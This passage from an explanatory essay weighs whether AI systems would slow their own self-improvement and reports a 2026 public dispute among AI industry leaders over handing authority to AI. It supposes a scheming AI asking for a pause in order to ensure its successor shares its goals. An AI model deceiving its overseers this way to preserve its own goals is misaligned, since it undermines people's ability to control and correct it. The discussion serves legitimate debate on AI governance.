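AI might also slow down for its own sake. If alignment is hard, a system that cares about its goals could refuse to build a smarter successor that might not share them. But *Alignment might be hard for us and easy for them* (frmsaul, 2026) warns against counting on this. People's values may be unusually narrow, like the range of temperatures they find comfortable, so that a future missing one important thing would seem terrible to them. If an AI's goals are easier to satisfy, it could tolerate a successor with slightly different goals and keep improving itself.

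An AI's caution is weak evidence that it is trustworthy, because a schemer might ask for the same six-month pause that an aligned AI would want for protecting people, and use it to make sure its successor shares its goals. Even a sincere request would achieve little if a rival were one month behind and refused to stop. The AI would have to negotiate with people and other AI systems, and it would face many of the same political obstacles that led people to consider a handoff.

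### The dispute among AI leaders

In November 2026, executives at leading AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should ever give to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think people will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in favor of handing some life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

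Amodei said it was absurd to suggest that he favored surrendering human free will, but Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build.

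Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has criticized what he calls a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will replace people as the driving force in society. In a Harvard lecture that he later adapted into an essay, he said people share this view because the outcome seems inevitable, not because they agree it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). A short window could produce similar resignation if companies decide that handoff is unavoidable and stop trying to gain more time.

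The handoff that Redwood Research describes falls between Amodei's two categories. People would keep final authority, so AI would not formally govern society. But it would do much more than complete a task, because it would make strategic decisions and build its own successors with very little supervision. Amodei said that AI development may need to slow or stop if AI helps build the next generation without adequate human supervision. Taken literally, that would rule out a full handoff, even by a company with only a month left.
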